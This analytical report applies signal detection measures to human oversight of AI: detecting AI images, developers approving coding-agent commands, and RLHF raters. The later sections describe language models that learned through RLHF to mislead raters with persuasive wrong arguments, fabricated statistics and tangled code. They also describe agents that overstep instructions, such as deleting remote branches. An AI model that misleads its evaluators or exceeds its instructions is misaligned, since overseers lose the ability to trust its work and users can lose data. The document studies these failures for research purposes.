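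Figures like these are hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate, which is the share of photographs that the same people wrongly call AI. Suppose it was 29% when the hit rate was 71%, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of 1.1. If false alarms rose to 46% as the hit rate fell to 54%, d′ fell to 0.2, and viewers lost most of their ability to tell the two kinds of image apart. If false alarms instead fell to 16%, d′ stayed at 1.1, and viewers only became more reluctant to say "AI". A test can avoid this ambiguity by mixing old and new AI images with the same photographs. Both sets of AI images then share one false-alarm rate, so a lower hit rate for the newer images means lower sensitivity.

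If the viewers were similar, and the task and the way of choosing images stayed the same, a fall in sensitivity means that the images changed. Such a change is plausible. An AI expert in CBS News' *Can you spot an AI image?* (July 2026) says that distorted fingers, unnatural eyes and other familiar giveaways have largely disappeared.

Accuracy depends heavily on the choice of images, though. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, tested 165 people on 120 deliberately difficult images, using AI images carefully curated from Midjourney. Average accuracy was 54%, the same as Epoch AI's figure for recent models, and it hardly improved when people repeated the quiz. A comparison of typical early images with recent ones picked for their realism would therefore show a fall in accuracy even if the generators had not improved. Hullman and Groh (2025), with Negar Kamali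 and others, collected almost 750,000 judgements from 50,444 people. Accuracy depended on whether a person had hand-picked the AI images, how complex the scene was, what kind of fault the image had and how long viewers saw it.

Better images may still contain cues. When fingers no longer show that an image is AI-generated, people who rely on them will fail to identify it, even if they could have done so from the skin or the lettering. People judging GPT-5's answers made a similar mistake when they kept treating length as a sign of AI.

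### Portraits that most viewers recognised

Viewers did far better in the data that Kim, Kim and colleagues analyse in *Frontier vision—language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026). The 1,667 participants, aged 20 to 69, each judged 20 faces one at a time, after four practice faces with feedback. Ten were photographs from the image-sharing site Flickr. For each of the other ten, ChatGPT-4o or Google's Imagen 3 described a photographed face in writing, then generated a new portrait from the description. Participants correctly identified 85.7% of the photographs and 84.7% of the AI portraits.

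The type of image may explain part of the gap between 85% and 54%. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues analysed about 287,000 judgements from an online quiz. People were right 62% of the time overall, and did best on human portraits and worst on landscapes. But in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues found that intelligence analysts initially judged 69% of portraits correctly, compared with 76% of candid scenes.

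Detection also depends on the generator. Kim and colleagues' participants caught 88.9% of the Imagen 3 portraits and 80.4% of the ChatGPT-4o ones. The false-alarm rate of 14.3% applies to both, so d′ was 2.3 for Imagen 3 and 1.9 for ChatGPT-4o. But ChatGPT-4o's image generator dates from 2025, so a recent generator is not enough to lower viewers' performance to 54%.

Age made the largest measured difference.

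| Age | Participants | Accuracy | Average d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20s | 764 | 88.5% | 2.33 |
| 30s | 534 | 87.7% | 2.27 |
| 40s | 169 | 80.5% | 1.76 |
| 50s | 121 | 71.8% | 1.24 |
| 60s | 79 | 65.9% | 0.87 |

More than three quarters of the participants were under 40, but age can account for only a small part of the gap. Giving each age group equal weight lowers overall accuracy from 85% to 79%, and even people in their sixties scored well above 54%.

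Motivation is harder to assess. The participants found the test through online communities and social media and took it unpaid, in return for a score. People who volunteer for such a test probably try harder than most, and may have seen more AI images. Kim and colleagues suggest that the public may be learning to recognise AI images as these images become more common, but they can't test this with their data.

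### A higher catch rate from a less sensitive judge

Kim and colleagues also gave the portraits to 19 AI models that can interpret images. Each model received four labelled examples, as the people had, and then judged 198 portraits, 66 of them photographs. One model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, correctly identified more of the AI portraits than people did.

| | Human viewers | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
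| Hit rate H | 84.7% | 96.2% |
| False-alarm rate F | 14.3% | 68.2% |
| z(H) | 1.02 | 1.77 |
| z(F) | −1.07 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F) | 2.09 | 1.30 |
| Criterion c | 0.02 | −1.12 |
| Percent correct, if half the images are AI | 85% | 64% |
| Likelihood ratio of an "AI" verdict | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| Likelihood ratio of a "photograph" verdict | 0.18 | 0.12 |

The model has a higher hit rate than human viewers because it labels images "AI" more readily, including 68% of photographs. Viewers with the human d′ could match its hit rate by lowering their cut-off for answering "AI", and would then wrongly flag 38% of photographs. The model judged so few images that its d′ is uncertain by roughly 0.5 either way, but even the top of that range is below the human d′.

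As the last row of the table shows, when the model calls an image a photograph, the odds that the image is AI fall to 0.12 of what they were, a larger drop than after the same verdict from a person. So even a rater that is fairly poor at telling AI images from photographs can give trustworthy passes if it passes very few images. The drawback is that an "AI" verdict from the model raises the odds by a factor of only 1.4, as the row above shows.

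Whether it is acceptable to dismiss so many genuine photographs depends on how the verdict is used. In December 2025, according to Kamali and colleagues, the British rail operator Network Rail halted trains after an AI image on social media showed severe damage to a bridge in Lancaster. The safety inspection delayed 32 services. A more suspicious viewer might have prevented the delay, but one who dismissed 68% of genuine photographs would eventually dismiss a real photograph of a damaged bridge.

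### Cues that people missed

By June 2026, Kim and colleagues had tested 14 models, and the best only matched people in their twenties and thirties. Two of the five models they added in July did clearly better on the same portraits. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached a d′ of 3.13, catching 87% of the AI portraits and wrongly flagging one of the 66 photographs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 3.41. It caught all 132 AI portraits but wrongly flagged 15 photographs, so its percent correct was no higher than that of people in their twenties. Its exact d′ depends on the correction used for a perfect hit rate, but even the lower end of its confidence interval, 3.10, is far above the youngest viewers' 2.33.

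If these models worked from the images alone, the portraits contained cues that most people had missed. A better judge can reveal such cues in any kind of output. Skilled readers have done this with AI text, and AI checkers have found errors in published papers.

Another possible explanation is that the newer models learned some of the answers in training. The test portraits have been on the public web since August 2025, and the researchers' data release shows which ones are AI-generated. Kim and colleagues write that such leakage would only strengthen their main conclusion. That would be true if the models had done worse than people despite the leakage, but these two did better, and leakage could be part of the reason.

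Specialised detection software provides some independent evidence that recent AI images contain cues. 杨 (2026), in *Pangram 正式发布其 AI 图像检测模型，准确率达 99.96%*, reports that Pangram Labs measured 99.96% accuracy for its new detector on a test set made with 12 current generators. This is the company's own figure, and it does not measure false alarms separately. The detector was 96.4% accurate on images of only 256 by 256 pixels.

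Software may also use statistical traces that no human eye could pick up. Four fifths of the people in the portrait test used a phone, and they couldn't zoom in. The differences between age groups are therefore better evidence about human oversight than the models' scores. People in their twenties had a d′ of 2.33 and people in their sixties had 0.87, although both groups saw portraits from the same pool on the same website. Many of the cues that the older group didn't use must have been visible to people, though differences in eyesight and screens may explain some of the gap.

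A better judge's explanations don't necessarily show which cues it used. The models often described a face as too smooth when they judged an image to be AI-generated, but they gave the same reason when they wrongly flagged photographs. After Kim and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and device, only one of the nine visual cues people could report using, skin or fabric texture, was associated with higher accuracy. Mentioning the eyes was associated with lower accuracy.

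### What half an hour of training changed

Training tests more directly whether people could have used a cue, because it changes the viewers but not the images. Kamali and colleagues had 32 US intelligence analysts judge 40 images, attend a 30-minute session with an expert, and judge 40 more. The expert showed them 50 AI images and pointed out typical faults, such as impossible anatomy, waxy textures, objects that couldn't work and inconsistent shadows. The session also included seven photographs with compression marks and similar defects, so that analysts would not treat every oddity as a sign of AI.

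The test images formed two sets, A and B. One group of analysts judged A before the training and B after it, and the other group did the reverse, so each set had both untrained and trained judges. The following shares of correct answers come from Kamali and colleagues' regression results.

| | Untrained analysts | Trained analysts |
|---|---|---|
| AI images, set A | 78% | 87% |
| AI images, set B | 77% | 84% |
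| Photographs, set A | 67% | 71% |
| Photographs, set B | 61% | 63% |

Sensitivity (d′) rose by 0.36, from roughly 1.1 to 1.5 (p = 0.003). The criterion moved by 0.12 towards saying "AI", which could be chance (p = 0.23), but with only 32 analysts, the experiment could easily have missed a real shift of that size. Accuracy on photographs did not fall. In an earlier training study that Kamali and colleagues discuss, accuracy on real faces fell by 5 percentage points while accuracy on AI faces rose by nearly 20.

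Kamali and colleagues report a larger overall gain of 9 percentage points, mostly from a 14-point improvement on photographs. These numbers appear to be mistaken, because they come from subtracting one group's change in accuracy from the other's. Since both groups had the training, the subtraction cancels its effect and leaves twice the difference in difficulty between sets A and B. Comparing trained with untrained analysts on the same set gives a gain of 5 or 6 points overall, about 8 on AI images and 3 on photographs. This agrees with the signal detection results, which average the two groups.

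Even the smaller gain means that the raters were partly responsible for the earlier failure. Untrained analysts got more of the same images wrong, so those images must have contained visible cues that the analysts did not yet know how to use. Practice could explain some of the improvement, since everyone's trained judgements were also their second batch of 40, but practice, like training, doesn't add cues to an image. Analysts could also have memorised the answers for a few test images that had appeared in the training session, but these made up only about 5% of the judgements.

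Trained analysts still misjudged about a quarter of the images. Some of those images may have had no visible cue, and others may have required more skill than anyone can learn in half an hour. More focused training can apparently produce better results. Yildirim (2026), in *Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery*, reports that researchers at the Australian National University trained people to look for six characteristics of AI faces, and that some of the trainees reached "near-perfect accuracy".

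Failed training is much weaker evidence about the images. In another experiment that Kamali and colleagues cite, people given a written checklist of cues without examples did not improve significantly. The images may have lacked those cues, or people may need to see an example of a waxy texture before they can recognise one.

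## Developers approving an AI agent's commands

A coding agent is an AI system that develops software by editing files and running commands on a computer. A wrong command can delete a day's work, publish private code or damage a live database, so coding agents commonly ask the user before they act. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, in manual mode the company's coding agent, Claude Code, stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or access the network. The user then approves or refuses the action at a permission prompt.

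Here the rater is the developer using the agent. Refusing a command counts as a flag, and approving it counts as a pass. The signal is a dangerous command, meaning one that would do serious harm or go beyond what the developer asked for. Unlike people who judge portraits in an online test, these raters are in the middle of other work, and every refusal delays it.

### What an approval rate leaves open

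Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August, the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but argues that such a high rate suggests many users approve by reflex.

The approval rate alone can't show whether users review commands carefully. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous. A careful user who stops 90% of the dangerous commands and wrongly refuses 3% of the safe ones will approve 96.9% of all commands. A user who reads nothing and refuses 3% of commands at random will approve 97%.

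Automatic reviewers have even higher approval rates. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI reviewer that decides whether OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, may act outside its sandbox, the restricted area in which it can work freely. The reviewer approves about 99% of real requests, but it refused 90.3% of artificial test cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. Its approval rate is therefore high because most real requests are harmless, and the same could be true of human users.

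The rise from 93% to 97% is just as ambiguous. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have proposed fewer bad commands. The approval rate also covers only the prompts users see, and users influence which ones appear. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

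### A dangerous command among the prompts

Anthropic's August article also describes a test with a positive control. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study, in which they worked in an environment built for the study rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

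The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's auto mode, in which an AI classifier reviews actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed six that testers refused. By subtraction, the testers and the classifier both rejected 137 commands and both allowed 110.

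| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the classifier and the testers had failed independently, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. They refused only six, so the commands the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too. Human approval would have added little as a second check.

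With this many testers, the 95% confidence interval for the human hit rate is fairly narrow, at roughly 12% to 16%. But Anthropic's article doesn't include a false-alarm rate for the testers or the classifier. The testers must have answered many harmless prompts during their sessions, and the share they refused would be their false-alarm rate.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports substitute figures for the classifier, from its March version. That version blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from the company's own staff and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had exceeded its instructions. Each of the 52 had been refused by an employee or flagged later, so the sample excludes dangers that everybody overlooked. Combining the March false-alarm rate of 0.4% with the August hit rate of 89% gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 3.9. That figure mixes two versions and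 two kinds of test, but it makes it unlikely that the classifier reached 89% simply by blocking nearly everything.

### An illustration with a borrowed false-alarm rate

The testers' false-alarm rate (F) is missing, but the refusal rate of ordinary users can stand in for it. Users refuse 3% of prompts, so F must be close to 3% if nearly all real commands are safe. The result is an illustration rather than a measurement because it combines testers in an experiment with users at work.

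With H at 13.6% and F at 3%, z(H) is −1.10 and z(F) is −1.88, so sensitivity is 0.78 and the criterion, c, is 1.49. The likelihood ratio of an approval is 0.864/0.97, or 0.89, so an approval lowers the odds that a command is dangerous by about a tenth. If 1 in 1,000 commands is dangerous before review, about 0.9 in 1,000 approved commands are dangerous.

Other values of F change some of these numbers far more than others.

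| Assumed F | d′ | c | Likelihood ratio of an approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.99 | 2.09 | 0.87 |
| 1% | 1.23 | 1.71 | 0.87 |
| 3% | 0.78 | 1.49 | 0.89 |
| 10% | 0.18 | 1.19 | 0.96 |

The assumption has little effect on how much evidence an approval provides. If testers refuse dangerous commands at least as often as safe ones, the likelihood ratio is between 0.86 and 1, so an approval lowers the odds that a command is dangerous by at most about 14%.

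The explanation for the misses depends heavily on F. If F is 0.1%, the testers resemble Carla, the imaginary rater who rarely reports the flaws she sees, and making refusals easier would help them. If F is 3%, they are closer to Ben and need clearer prompts or more knowledge. Anthropic's published figures show that these approvals were worth little, but they aren't enough to choose between the two remedies.

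### Rare dangers and long sessions

Research on visual search suggests why people might approve a command that they would recognise as dangerous if they were expecting a dangerous one. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion rises when targets are rare, which is part of what psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as stubborn and cites evidence of it even in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

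Anthropic's testers faced similar rarity, with one dangerous command in a session that could include 50 or more harmless ones.

Part of the low-prevalence effect may be motor habit. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes how observers who nearly always answer "absent" can develop a motor bias towards that response and give it too quickly. A user who has clicked "approve" forty times in an hour could develop the same bias towards approving. Attention can also drift. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tracked mind wandering in 60 people as they searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials, and concluded that mind wandering was the main reason people missed rare targets.

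If users approve some prompts unread, their average d′ can be misleading. Suppose a developer reads 15% of prompts and approves the rest unread. On the prompts she reads, she stops 90% of dangerous commands and 2% of safe ones, for a d′ of 3.3. Over all prompts, her H is 13.5%, her F is 0.3% and her d′ appears to be only 1.6. Teaching her more about dangerous commands would help very little, but showing her fewer prompts might help a lot. A record of how long each prompt stayed on her screen could reveal that she was approving prompts unread.

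The testers also stopped a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Psychologists call such a decline a vigilance decrement. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace its study to experiments Mackworth published in 1948, in which people detected fewer brief targets the longer they kept watch. Since the early 1960s, researchers have explained the decline by lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion for reporting a target, or both. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites an argument that much of the decline is a shift in criterion caused by falling motivation and effort.

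False alarms could help decide between these explanations. Suppose again that F was 3% early in the session. If the testers' sensitivity fell and their cut-off stayed the same, F would remain at 3% while d′ dropped from 0.93 to 0.24. If only the cut-off rose, F would fall to about 0.5%. *Beyond detection rate* warns that this method fails when false alarms start near zero, because they can barely fall further.

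The drop from 17% to 5% also compares different people, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Anthropic does not say how the vendor chose when to make the swap. If the timing wasn't random, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been those who clicked through quickly from the beginning.

Developers' own accounts do fit a decline in care. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. Of these, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 47.7% said they read requests carefully.

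People can do much better when overreach is common and the prompt is easy to understand. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 34 people without software backgrounds to approve or refuse all 18 actions in an AI assistant's simulated day, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including any recipient or amount of money, and participants spent about eight seconds on each decision. They refused 59.6% of the overreaching actions and 5.9% of the required ones, for a d′ of 1.8. The odds of overreach among approved actions were less than half the odds among all 18.

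The experiment differs from Anthropic's in too many ways to show which difference mattered. But the rarity of overreach can't fully explain the misses. In a second group, a model automatically approved eight required actions, so the 44 participants reviewed only the other ten, seven of which were overreach. Participants still approved 46% of the overreaching actions.

Some of those approvals may not have been mistakes. In the first group, 88% of participants allowed the assistant to call the airport and confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many travellers would welcome. Only 21% let it announce their trip in a public post.

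### Rejecting plans but approving commands

Users do refuse some of Claude Code's requests for approval. Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of permission prompts.

The overall refusal rate is an average of F and H, weighted by the base rate, so it always lies between them. If users judged plans as the testers judged dangerous commands, with an H of 13.6% and an F no higher than that, they would reject at most 13.6% of plans, even if every plan was flawed. Users actually reject nearly three times that share, so a general habit of approving whatever appears on the screen can't explain the testers' low hit rate, unless the testers were very unlike ordinary users.

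The gap between 39% and 3% doesn't by itself show that users neglect commands. Someone who catches 80% of flaws and has a false-alarm rate of 0.5% would produce both figures if 3% of commands and 48% of plans were flawed. Plans could plausibly be unsatisfactory that often, since a user may reject one just to have the agent revise it. Only the test with dangerous commands makes inattention the more likely explanation.

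In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked developers who use coding agents how they review both the code an agent writes and the actions it asks them to approve. Of 203 developers, 105 said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code. Yet 61% of these careful reviewers often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be chance. Approving actions this way was more common among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents (70%) than among those who didn't (43%).

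One specific habit did carry over. Developers who inspected diffs, which show what changed in each file, less often approved four of the seven types of action without close review. These four included destructive commands and access to secret files.

Users may also be judging whether a command fits the task rather than whether it is safe. When Wu and colleagues asked why developers interrupt an agent, 65% mentioned that it had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and only 34% that it was about to run a risky command. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 67.3% of practitioners were less willing to grant a request that didn't fit the task. Checking for fit will catch an irrelevant command, but not a dangerous one that looks like a natural next step. In an example that Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions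 of the code). The agent issued a command to delete branches from the remote repository, although the user might have meant only the local copies.

### A test machine and an interested company

The testers had little reason to protect a machine that wasn't theirs. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. A tester who recognised the danger but thought nothing of value was at risk could reasonably have approved the command, and this would have counted as a miss. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* supports this concern, as it found that rewards weaken the low-prevalence effect in visual search. Developers with their own files at stake might therefore refuse more than 13.6% of the time.

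Indifference to the machine does not readily explain why testers refused commands less often as a session went on, unless their indifference grew. The testers also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. The share of sessions that start without permission prompts shows that many users have given up this protection altogether on their own machines.

Real dangerous commands can also be harder to spot than the planted ones, whose text made the danger clear. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links 31 of the 290 reports it analysed to prompts that show a command but not its effect on files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code that script contains. Even an attentive developer can't judge such a command from the prompt alone, so developers might catch a smaller share of these dangers than they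 did in the test.

Anthropic also had an AI model grade the harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence avoids the problem of the test machine, but users chose their own mode and may have based that choice on the task. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. If the systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the share with severe harm would be lower there even if auto mode prevented no harm.

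Anthropic has an interest in all these results. It published them to justify making auto mode the default, and the same article advertises that business customers who adopt the mode produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). The article doesn't list the dangerous commands used in the test. If they closely matched the classifier's rules for what to block, its 89% result would overstate how well it handles other dangers. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation of an earlier version on deliberately ambiguous cases, found a higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported.

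The human result is less vulnerable to that problem, because the testers weren't working from the classifier's rules, but it does depend on who they were. Anthropic's text refers to them as professional testers, while a chart caption reproduced by Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, refers to them as developers. People who rarely use a command line might not recognise a dangerous command however closely they read it. Willison, a blogger who writes about AI security, accepts that constant approval requests wear people out, but notes that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims, especially about attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads.

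Even so, a modest bias in the choice of commands could not explain the gap between 800 and six. The gap supports the claim that the classifier stops more of the obvious dangers than people do when they click through prompts during a coding session. It does not show that the classifier outperforms someone who reads every command closely, and in March Anthropic wrote that replacing such a person with auto mode was arguably a step backwards. The company still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which works only if they read those prompts more carefully than most of the testers seem to have.

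## Evaluators judging models trained to win approval

An evaluator's approval of a chatbot's answer may shape later versions of the chatbot, whereas a developer's approval of a command affects one action. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a language model's outputs, and developers train a reward model to predict those ratings. They then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Developers use a reward model because training requires far more ratings than people could supply.

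This is a problem for anyone who measures raters' sensitivity once and keeps using the figure. Suppose 1,000 answers contain 40 obvious errors and 40 subtle ones, and raters catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, with no false alarms. Their hit rate is 50%. Training then leaves only 4 obvious errors, because obvious errors lower the model's approval. If the model has learned to answer the other 36 questions correctly, 44 errors remain and the hit rate drops to 17%. If it has only learned to make those 36 wrong answers look right, all 80 errors remain, 76 of them subtle, and the hit rate drops to 14%. In that second case, raters would flag about 11 answers, and someone who still trusted the old hit rate would infer that 22 were wrong instead of 80.

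Both changes win approval. Researchers call the second reward hacking, which means a model earns more reward without getting better at the task.

### An experiment with human raters

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes errors harder for people to see. They trained two language models of about 7 billion parameters, far weaker than today's, and asked people to judge their outputs from before and after the training.

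| | QuALITY | APPS |
|---|---|---|
| The model's task | Choose one of two answers to a question about a long passage, and argue for it | Write a Python program that solves an algorithmic problem |
| Raters | 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students | 10 engineering and computer science students |
| Time per output | 3 minutes | 10 minutes |
| What raters could consult | The passage | The program, which they could run on inputs of their own |
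| Reference answer | Verdict of three to five people with no time limit | About 34 automatic tests per problem |

Wen and colleagues sampled 250 questions from each collection. Raters didn't know which version of the model had produced an output, never saw the same question twice and earned more for correct verdicts. They stated their confidence that the output was correct on a five-step scale, and anything above 50% counted as approval, so "unsure" counted as a rejection. The researchers had hired 45 freelancers and 20 students and dropped those who did badly in a trial round, including some who agreed with whatever the model argued, so the remaining raters were probably better than average.

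For the reading questions, Wen and colleagues did two training runs. One used a task-specific reward model trained on people's earlier verdicts about arguments of this kind. The other used a general reward model trained on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers. For the programs, there weren't enough human verdicts to train a reward model. Raters in a pilot study had written only two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This reward correlated with a human rater's verdicts almost as strongly as a second rater's verdicts did (0.59 versus 0.63).

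Wen and colleagues call a wrong answer that a rater approves a "false positive", because they count approval as the positive result. In this report, the positive result is detecting a flaw, so the same error is a miss.

| Before → after training | QuALITY, task-specific reward | QuALITY, general reward | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Misses (share of wrong outputs approved) | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
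| Evaluation error (share of all verdicts that were wrong) | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed. In the run with the general reward, it fell by 1.8 points.

The miss rates cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, which makes it possible to distinguish between the two possibilities in the example of the 80 errors. On these questions, the miss rate rose by 18 to 24 points after training, so the wrong answers themselves had become more convincing. If training had only corrected the obvious errors, the errors on these questions would have been subtle all along, and raters would have missed them equally often before and after.

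Carelessness doesn't explain the rise in errors. Raters of the reading answers used their full three minutes with both versions, and raters of the programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. A few gullible raters don't explain it either, since the error rate rose for 71% of raters with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% with the programs.

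The raters' comments suggest that training made the reading model's arguments for wrong answers more convincing. Before training, the arguments were often easy to dismiss. Some began by defending one option and ended defending the other, and some offered invented evidence that was irrelevant or made no sense. After training, the arguments were consistent, and the invented evidence seemed to support them. In one case the model made up economic statistics, complete with named researchers, and the rater cited them as the reason for agreeing.

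The trained programs had fewer of the faults that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. They also used fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters gave up on following the code and relied on running tests. One problem asked whether a set of points could lie on two parallel lines. The untrained model's program passed 58% of the full set of tests, but its structure was so clear that the rater saw a missing condition without running anything. The trained model's program passed only 33%, but it passed all three of the rater's tests, and the rater approved it.

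### Where the extra approvals went

The published rates show how many of the additional approvals were mistakes. Approvals consist of right approvals and wrong approvals. Errors consist of wrong approvals and wrong rejections, and correct answers consist of right approvals and wrong rejections. Adding approval to error and subtracting correctness therefore leaves the wrong approvals, counted twice:

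wrong approvals = (approval + error − correctness) / 2

The same formula works for changes. With the general reward, Wen and colleagues found that approval rose by 9.4 points and the evaluators' error rate by 7.4, while correctness fell by 1.8. Wrong approvals therefore rose by 9.3 per 100 answers and right approvals by only 0.1. For the programs, if correctness is assumed to be unchanged, nearly all of the 14.3-point rise in approval went to wrong programs. With the task-specific reward, on the same assumption, wrong approvals rose by 10.8 points and right approvals fell by 4.8.

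The main change in the raters was a loss of sensitivity. If they had only become more lenient, they would have approved more correct outputs too, and that didn't happen in any of the three runs.

An error rate of 58.5% is worse than tossing a coin, but it isn't enough to show that sensitivity (d′) was negative, meaning that raters found wrong answers more believable than right ones. If 80% of a model's answers were wrong, and raters approved 75% of the wrong ones and 85% of the right ones, their error rate would be 63% even though their d′ was about 0.4. Approving everything gives an error rate equal to the share of wrong answers, and rejecting everything gives one equal to the share of right answers. An error rate shows that d′ is negative only if it is higher than both of these shares.

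Correctness was close to one half in this experiment. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026), a critique of the work, puts it at about 52% before training and 50% after in the general-reward run. The task-specific run started from the same model, and training hardly changed its correctness either. The raters' error rate of 58.5% therefore points to a d′ below zero. If exactly half of the answers were right, raters approved about 65% of the wrong answers and only 48% of the right ones.

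The estimates below assume that half of the reading answers and 35% of the programs were correct both before and after training. They are rough because the miss rates come from only some of the questions.

| Before → after training | Sensitivity d′ | Likelihood ratio of an approval |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward | 0.4 → −0.4 | 0.7 → 1.4 |
| QuALITY, general reward | 0.5 → 0.1 | 0.7 → 0.95 |
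| APPS | 0.9 → 0.3 | 0.45 → 0.8 |

An evaluator's approval of a program cut the odds that it was wrong by more than half before training, and by about a fifth afterwards. Approval of a reading answer was weak evidence that it was correct before training, and almost no evidence after training with the general reward.

The evidence that sensitivity fell is stronger than the evidence that it became negative. If each of the 250 outputs received one verdict, the 58.5% error rate has a margin of error of at least six points either way, so the true rate could be only just above half. It seems safe to say that training brought sensitivity in this run down to about zero or lower. A larger sample would be needed to establish whether raters trusted wrong answers more than right ones, as the readers of specially selected AI profiles did.

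### A fault in the training

Wen and colleagues presented their result as a side effect of standard RLHF, without any deliberate attempt to produce a misleading model. Chandna and colleagues set out to build on the experiment but doubted that description after reading its code.

Chandna and colleagues found that the reading model had rarely seen enough of a passage to answer the question. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the training code cut each one off after 482. When they asked GPT-4o whether the shortened passages still settled the questions, it judged that 86% to 88% did not. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the reading model's argument, and none of the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it.

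A model in this position can't learn to be right most of the time, and being right wouldn't reliably raise its reward, but it can still learn to be persuasive. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training with the general reward, the model ended up giving the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time and arguing for it. The starting model had already answered B in 88.5% of cases.

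The programming run had a milder form of this issue. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and the model's programs could be no longer than 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that this limit may have encouraged the dense code that raters found hard to follow, but they do not expect it to explain most of the effect.

They then ran a corrected version of the training with the general reward. Both models saw the full story, and the newer Llama 3.1 replaced Llama 2 and had to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original run it had slipped from about 52% to 50%. The reward also rose, so in this version higher reward went with more accurate answers.

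To find out which change mattered, Chandna and colleagues also trained the newer model with the stories shortened again. Its accuracy stayed close to guessing, which shows how much the missing text mattered. In the original run, accuracy had fallen as the reward rose, but this time it didn't. They write at one point that the missing text was entirely responsible for the original reward hacking. Their comparison doesn't support a claim that strong, because removing the text again didn't bring the reward hacking back. The older model, or the lack of reasoning before the answer, must have contributed.

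The original team defended both features of the training as realistic. They replied that truncation is common in widely used training software, and that companies with less computing power than the largest laboratories still have to accept it. They had withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, because human raters with little time can't check a long text for every answer, and because the judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the whole story either. They stand by the claim that the deception was unintended, but accept that people may disagree about what counts as unintended.

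The second part of this reply is somewhat persuasive. Many people who rate AI outputs can't check the underlying material, and a reward model trained on their verdicts will share that weakness. But the judges in the earlier study had other sources of information, and the raters in this experiment had the passage for three minutes, so a reward model that never sees any of the passage is a poor imitation of either group. The paper also omits these features of the training, so readers can't easily judge how far the result applies elsewhere.

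### What the critique leaves standing

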